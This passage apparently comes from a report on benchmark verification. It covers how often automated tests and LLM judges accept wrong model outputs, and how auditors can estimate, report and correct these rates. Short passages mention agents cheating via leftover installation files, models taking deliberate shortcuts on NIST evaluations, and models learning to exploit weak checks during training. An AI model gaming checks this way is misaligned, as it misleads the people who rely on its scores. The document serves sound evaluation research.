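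PPI gives a similar answer for the earlier version. In the 200 hand-labelled tasks, 34% of the gold queries were wrong and SALUS flagged 38.5%, so it overcounted by 4.5 points. Subtracting this from 42.8% gives about 38%. The hand labels alone give 34%, with an interval from 28% to 41%.

Zhou and colleagues also built a set of 298 tasks to test SALUS, and 56% of the gold queries in that set are wrong. That share can't be used to estimate the error rate in BIRD as a whole, because they deliberately included errors that the BIRD team had already corrected.

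None of these intervals accounts for disagreement about what counts as an error. Other audits of BIRD that Zhou and colleagues cite report error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently. That range is much wider than the sampling uncertainty in the table.

### Why a rate may not transfer to another generator

Iyengar measured false-acceptance rates on HumanEval ranging from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for a strong one, so correcting one model's pass rate with another model's false-acceptance rate can be badly misleading. Suppose developers measured 1.5% on a weak model and used it to correct a strong model's pass rate of 60%. If the tests accept all correct programs, the developers would estimate that the strong model is right 59% of the time. If the strong model's own false-acceptance rate is 31%, the estimate should be 42%.

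Iyengar found a partial remedy for checks that give a score, though it can't be used for tests that only pass or fail, which have no score to adjust. With one fixed passing score, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers from a large Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 still accepted the large model's wrong answers more often.

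A model used as a check may also be more lenient towards its own outputs than towards those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A false-acceptance rate measured on other models' mistakes would therefore be too low for a model that checks its own answers.

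Reusing error rates can even reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler had language models judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, one judge's $t-f$ was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler measured the error rates on one model's answers and used them for both, a corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $t-f$ separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. The interval for the difference must include zero to justify sharing, but that doesn't prove sharing is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

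### Retrying until the check accepts

Developers often let a model keep trying until the check accepts something. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, and the check accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. On any attempt, the chance of a correct acceptance is 5% and the chance of a wrong one is $0.95 \times 0.10$, or 9.5%. Together these make 14.5%, so the chance that a task passes within $N$ attempts is $1 - 0.855^N$:

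| Attempts allowed | Tasks that pass | Passed with a correct output | Passed with a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 54% | 19% | 36% |
| 10 | 79% | 27% | 52% |
| 20 | 96% | 33% | 63% |

After 20 attempts, 96% of tasks pass, but 66% of the accepted outputs are wrong ($9.5/14.5$). This share is the same in every row, as Iyengar's precision ceiling implies. With a perfect check, 20 attempts would solve 64% of tasks. False acceptances end the search too early and prevent nearly half of those successes.

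Stroebl and colleagues pointed out this limit in 2024. Here, at most 34.5% of tasks can end with a correct output, so a model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt would do better than this one does with any number of retries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for developers who collect training data by sampling until an output passes the check.

In practice, the wrong share usually rises with more attempts because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are like those above and the model is right 90% of the time on the other half. About 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong after one attempt and about 33% after 20, because the easy tasks passed early and most of the later acceptances come from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern on HumanEval. They also found that if a wrong output did four times as much harm as a correct one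 did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated retries with stored solutions to CodeContests problems. Llama 3 8B, the model that wrote them, was right on only about 2% of attempts. It had an average of 16 attempts per problem and stopped working on a problem once the check accepted a solution. Bae added false acceptances at several rates:

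| False-acceptance rate | Problems truly solved | Problems with a wrong solution accepted | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 16.6% | 74% |
| 2% | 5.2% | 30.8% | 86% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 78.5% | 94% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 96% |

Three quarters of the accepted solutions were wrong, even though the false-acceptance rate was only 1%. For most accepted solutions to be right, that rate has to be small compared with the model's chance of being right, which here was only 2%.

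### When errors persist

The calculation with 20 attempts assumes that attempts on a task are independent and that every wrong attempt has the same 10% chance of acceptance. In practice, errors often repeat across attempts, because a missing test stays missing and a model may keep making the same mistake.

Suppose instead that one task in ten has tests that accept anything, and the tests for the other nine never accept a wrong output. The average false-acceptance rate is still 10%. After 20 attempts, about 68% of tasks pass, and only 14% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The badly tested tasks nearly all end with a wrong output on the first attempt, but retrying can't add false acceptances on the others. The average rate alone can't predict the result of retrying. Auditors also need to know how the rate varies between tasks, unless they audit the final outputs of the whole retry process.

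The model's accuracy also varies between tasks. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 maths problems. With ten attempts at each problem, it solves 61% of the set, because it almost never solves 44 of them. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96%.

Checking the same output several times, such as by asking a language model to judge it again, can catch fewer wrong outputs than the average false-acceptance rate suggests, because some wrong outputs are more likely than others to pass each check. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong output its own chance $q$ of passing one check, so its chance of passing $k$ checks is $q^k$. The overall false-acceptance rate is the average of $q^k$ over all wrong outputs, which can be much higher than $\bar{q}^k$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q$.

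With the original 5% accuracy and 10% average false-acceptance rate, the wrong share would change as follows. In the last column, one wrong output in ten passes every time and the rest never pass:

| Checks that an output must pass | Wrong share if errors are independent | Wrong share if errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 16% | 66% |
| 3 | 2% | 66% |

Real checks probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Auditors can find out where by running the repeated checks on outputs they know are wrong and counting how many pass every check, instead of multiplying the rate for a single check by itself.

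### Bounds for unresolved cases

The worked example assumed that the auditors could settle every case. Suppose instead that they could not settle 8 of the 100 sampled acceptances or 6 of the 100 sampled rejections:

| | Right | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled acceptances | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Sampled rejections | 5 | 89 | 6 |

Between 12% and 20% of the accepted outputs are wrong, depending on how many of the eight unresolved ones are wrong.

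The false-acceptance rate is lowest if all the unresolved accepted outputs are right and all the unresolved rejected outputs are wrong. Then 72 wrong outputs were accepted and 380 were rejected, the same as before, so the rate is 72/452, or 15.9%. The rate is highest if the reverse is true, with 120 wrong outputs accepted and 356 rejected, which gives 120/476, or 25.2%. The false-rejection rate, bounded in the same way, is between 3.6% and 8.4%.

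These bounds don't include sampling error. A simple way to include it is to take the lower end of the confidence interval for the lowest case and the upper end for the highest. The false-acceptance rate then lies between about 10% and 33%, compared with 10% to 24% when the auditors settled every case. Labelling more outputs would narrow the part of this range that comes from sampling error, but the gap between 15.9% and 25.2% would remain unless the auditors settled more cases.

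Many audits drop the unresolved cases. Here that would give a false-acceptance rate of about 17%, which is right only if the unresolved outputs are correct as often as the settled ones in the same group. They may well be correct less often, because subtle errors are harder to settle than obvious ones. Dropping cases can also leave too few labels where they matter most. Ravikumar dropped only four undecided items out of 205, but two of them came from the small group of films outside the MovieLens catalogue, which left only three labels there.

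## Reporting false acceptance beside the pass rate

Most people who read a pass rate want to know how many of the outputs are right. Audit counts can help them work that out, but only if the report explains what the auditors counted and how. Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for automatic bug repair, after examining 33 studies and audits of how patches get accepted:

| Part of the record | Contents |
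|---|---|
| Task and exposure | The task, the model version, and the tests and feedback that the model saw while working |
| Production of candidates | How many patches the system tried, how it chose one and when it stopped |
| Tests | Which tests the auditors used and where the expected results came from |
| Execution | Software versions, the result of each test, reruns, and skipped or unfinished tests |
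| Human verdicts | The evidence for each verdict, disagreements and uncertain cases |
| Totals | Counts by outcome with the denominator at every stage, variation between runs, and the cost of checking |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether this record leads to better decisions. The record also omits a confidence interval for the error rates, which any report based on a sample needs. With the interval added, most of the record suits other checkable formats too.

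The version and settings of the check are easy to leave out of a report, but they can change the result completely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) ran identical inputs through several answer-checking programs. The share of answers in scientific notation that passed ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the program. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Each program was working as designed, but the differences were undocumented.

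Reports should also count the times a check reached no verdict. Yin and colleagues keep crashes and time-outs in the denominator but don't count them as correct verdicts. Suppose a check receives 100 wrong outputs, rejects 70, accepts 10 and crashes on 20. Its false-acceptance rate is 10%. Leaving out the crashes would make it 12.5%, and subtracting the 70% rejection rate from 100% would make it 30%. Reporting all three counts avoids this confusion.

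Combining the two error rates into one score hides which kind of error the check makes. Yin and colleagues' main score is the percentage of correct outputs accepted plus the percentage of wrong outputs rejected, minus 100. The check in the 1,000-output example would score 80, and so would a check that accepted 4% of wrong outputs and rejected 16% of correct ones.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests checks before developers use them in training, sets a good example by listing the numbers of wrong and correct outputs separately. Those numbers also show the limits of its best result, a false-acceptance rate of 0.000 for its strict checks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which can't show uncertainty when there are no errors. The maths check was tested on 120 wrong answers in each of ten runs. Even if all 1,200 were independent,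 the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.25%. The tests for tool calls and code included no correct outputs, so a check that rejected everything would also have had a false-acceptance rate of zero.

### A model report and a poor one

Suppose the 1,000 outputs in the worked example came from 1,000 different tasks, with one attempt at each. The result fits on a single line:

> Model 2.1 passed 600 of 1,000 tasks (60.0%) on version 1.3 of the tests, with one attempt per task. The false-acceptance rate was 15.9% (95% interval 10–24%), and the false-rejection rate was 3.6% (95% interval 1.6–8.2%). Two experts judged 100 random acceptances and 100 random rejections and left none unresolved.

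A small table has room for the counts:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 60.0% | exact for this batch | 600 of 1,000 outputs |
| Wrong share among accepted outputs | 12% | 7–20% | 12 of 100 sampled acceptances |
| False-acceptance rate | 15.9% | 10–24% | about 72 of 452 wrong outputs |
| False-rejection rate | 3.6% | 1.6–8.2% | about 20 of 548 correct outputs |
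| Share of outputs that are correct | 54.8% | 51–59% | about 548 of 1,000 outputs |

The auditors should note under the table that the wrong outputs were the model's own ordinary mistakes. If they had also searched for wrong outputs that pass, they would report the result separately, with the searcher, its number of attempts and the feedback it received. If the experts had left 8 acceptances and 6 rejections unresolved, the auditors would report a false-acceptance rate of 16–25%, widened to 10–33% to include sampling error.

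The report should also say which outputs the figures describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. The figures in the table describe only this batch. Estimates of the model's performance on similar tasks in general would need an interval for the pass rate too, about 57–63%, and a wider interval for the share correct, about 50–60%.

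Here is a poor report of the same audit:

> Our model solves 60% of tasks. Experts checked 200 outputs and found a false positive rate of only 6%.

The 6% is the 12 wrong acceptances divided by all 200 audited outputs. The tests had rejected half of those outputs, and a rejected output cannot be a false acceptance. If the experts had judged 50 accepted and 150 rejected outputs instead, the same calculation would have given about 3%. A reader who applied the 6% to the 600 accepted outputs would expect 36 wrong ones, but 12 of the 100 accepted outputs in the audit were wrong, which suggests 72. The report also leaves out the false rejections, the uncertainty and the versions, and its word "solves" implies that every accepted output is correct.

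### Why Wu and colleagues do not pool rates

Wu and colleagues decline to combine the rates from their 33 sources into one typical figure, because the studies count different things. In Le and colleagues' study, two test generators exposed 51 of 189 patches as wrong (27%). In a later study, generated tests exposed 274 of 381 (72%). Researchers had already labelled all 381 as wrong, but the 189 included correct patches. Dividing the 51 by the 152 patches that most developers judged wrong raises the first rate only to 34%. The remaining gap could come from the patches, the time limits, the source of the labels or the tests. Even on the same 381 patches, another procedure exposed only 143.

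Pooling can hide differences between sets of patches. PATCH-SIM, a tool that judges patches by how they change a program's execution, rejected none of 29 correct machine-written patches and 16 of 194 developers' patches. In a later reassessment, it rejected 3 of 10 correct patches. The pooled false-rejection rate is 19 in 233, or about 8%. This is almost the same as the rate for developers' patches, which make up most of the total, so it is a poor guide to the rate for machine-written patches. Many studies also reuse the same benchmarks, so treating them as independent would make a pooled interval too narrow.

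### Which rate answers which question

| Question | Rate to use | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Share of outputs that are correct | Estimate the check's errors separately for each model |
| Is this accepted output safe to use? | Wrong share among accepted outputs | Sample the same model's accepted outputs, with the same number of retries |
| Which tasks are suitable for training? | False-acceptance and false-rejection rates for each task, plus the result of a search | Use outputs from the model in training, and repeat as it changes |

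Someone using a single output may only need to try again after a false rejection, but after a false acceptance they use a wrong output. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, where a model loses credit for a false rejection, but false acceptances limit the accuracy that resampling can reach. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is an average and can be much higher on hard tasks.

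For training, an average over tasks can be misleading because a model can learn to exploit the few tasks with weak checks. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites research in which systematic false acceptances made training stall or collapse, and the outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. Removing or repairing the worst tasks would therefore be better than judging the collection by its average.

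### Publishing a corrected score

Benchmark maintainers who discover false acceptances can publish a corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this when language models grade the answers, with the correction made by the Rogan–Gladen formula and reported with a confidence interval. In the worked example, the published score would fall from 60.0% to 54.8%. The corrected score is closer to what most readers want to know, but it is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it.

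Measuring those error rates once and applying them to every model would save a lot of labelling. But a single correction can't fix a ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every pass rate and divides by the same number. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program, 10% of model A's wrong programs and 25% of model B's:

| Model | Truly correct | Pass rate | Corrected with a shared rate of 17.5% | Corrected with the model's own rate |
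|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55.0% | 45.5% | 50% |
| B | 46% | 59.5% | 50.9% | 46% |

Model A is better, but B has the higher pass rate. The shared correction widens B's lead from 4.5 points to 5.5. Only the separate corrections rank A above B.

Fiedler simulated a similar problem with two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge separated right answers from wrong ones better for one model ($t-f$ of 0.6) than for the other (0.3). A shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's $t-f$ with an interval.

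Error rates differ between models on a real leaderboard. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026). The stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's accepted patches, and the agents differed by more than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents' scores were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart.

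When Dong and colleagues removed the rejected patches, 8 of the 18 untied neighbouring pairs in the ranking changed places. Removing the same share of accepted patches at random also reversed about eight pairs, so the reversals are not strong evidence for correcting the ranking. The order of neighbours was already mostly noise, and the corrected order was no more reliable.

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting groups of agents that the benchmark can't tell apart, rather than individual ranks. The correction shrank the top group from 23 agents to 5. Corrected scores can therefore be useful for broad comparisons, provided most of the stronger tests' rejections are correct.

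### Publishing the raw score with the audit counts

Maintainers can instead leave the pass rate uncorrected and publish the audit counts beside it. Readers can then calculate the rate they need, and recalculate it if the definition of an error changes. In Zhang's audit of MBPP, the share of rejected programs confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang found more faulty tests. A score corrected using the early verdicts would have needed revising, but the raw pass rate would not.

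However, many readers will look only at the headline pass rate, and a leaderboard sorted by it would still put model B above model A, regardless of the notes. Maintainers can reduce this problem by showing the estimated share correct, with its interval, next to each pass rate. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, similarly recommend publishing scores that take account of an audit alongside raw pass rates.

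This seems the best default because it shows both the original result and the evidence against it. It needs enough labels for each model. If there are too few, maintainers can still publish the counts but should not use them to rank similar models.

### Repairing the check and rescoring every model

A repaired check deals with each model's errors directly, so nobody has to assume that all models share an error rate. Repair works best when auditors can identify a specific fault. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, proposed changes to 22 tasks, including one in which leftover installation files allowed agents to cheat.

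If a repair changes what a task requires, rescoring old outputs is not enough. The agents have to be run again, because the old outputs were attempts at a different task. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems behind the Terminal-Bench 2 changes and classed ten as problems with the instructions. Rerunning agents can be expensive, and the developers of older agents may no longer be able to run them.

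Deleting faulty tasks takes less work than adding tests, but it can move scores in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to look for faults in benchmark tasks. When they removed every SWE-bench Verified task with a flagged problem, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. Removing only tasks with major problems raised it to 84.1%. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* had lowered scores substantially. Both results are possible because a benchmark can have some tests that reject correct work and others that accept wrong work.

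Removing all flagged tasks also changed the ranking. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. Some of the deleted tasks may have been sound. Reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the reports in a sample of 56 major problems flagged across 12 benchmarks. They agreed with 92% of a separate sample of 25 from SWE-bench Verified.

Maintainers who repair a check should run it on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, give the new benchmark its own version number and keep the old scores available. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in the check for a change in the models.

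### Withdrawing the benchmark

Withdrawing a check makes sense when it barely separates right outputs from wrong ones, or when repairing it would take more work than building a replacement. But the replacement can also have serious faults, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro, which it then stopped recommending.

Replacing benchmarks also makes progress harder to follow. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, from seven AI companies. Only a third of the agent benchmark results were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship model, meaning that the benchmark, version, set of tasks and testing software all matched. Faulty tests are only one reason for this turnover. Maintainers who withdraw a benchmark can reduce the problem by publishing its final scores and audit counts and running a few models on both the old benchmark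 and the new one.

### What guidance asks for and what developers disclose

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed checklist for agent benchmarks. To meet it, benchmark builders who use a language-model judge need evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people. Those who use test suites need to verify the tests and measure their quality with an objective metric such as code coverage, though coverage is a poor substitute for a false-acceptance rate.

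Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results. In one benchmark, τ-bench, an agent that returned empty responses passed the airline tasks 38% of the time. A few benchmark developers now report on these issues themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist for its own benchmark and names the lack of a human comparison as its main gap. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, describes pre-release audits for two opposite scoring errors.

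Government guidance focuses more on general uncertainty than on false acceptance. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes that includes those of the US and the UK, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample, report uncertainty and label versions clearly. It does not recommend publishing separate false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. Evaluators could therefore follow this advice with a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time, even if nearly all its errors were false acceptances. The document also does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results.

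NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES still linked to the initial draft in July. NIST has criticised benchmark results that leave out error bars. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, guidance for a UK government-hosted collection of evaluations, asks developers to test the code that searches responses for patterns, including on unusual cases. Such tests can find faults in a check, but they don't measure how often it accepts wrong outputs.

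The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it sets requirements for companies that sign it. As NAAIMES notes, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A false-acceptance rate would be natural evidence of internal validity, although none of those three terms specifically requires one.

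Published false-acceptance rates can be hard to find, even for well-known benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) tried to combine three layers of validity for five widely used benchmark configurations but could not calculate the scoring layer for any of them. Dong and colleagues' survey of model cards recorded which benchmarks the companies used, not whether they gave false-acceptance rates, so it doesn't show how common that disclosure is. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published some related evidence, listing examples of models cheating on its evaluations and the percentage of logs affected. These percentages cover shortcuts that look deliberate but not ordinary mistakes that pass.

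Some audits also look only at failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded failures and found that 16 (10.7%) were really successes. An audit of failures can't show how many recorded successes were wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, researchers found 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false acceptances. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. False rejections may really be more common, but they are also more likely to be found, because people usually have less reason to investigate a pass than a failure. Developers who publish a pass rate could start to correct for this by having someone read a random sample of the passes.
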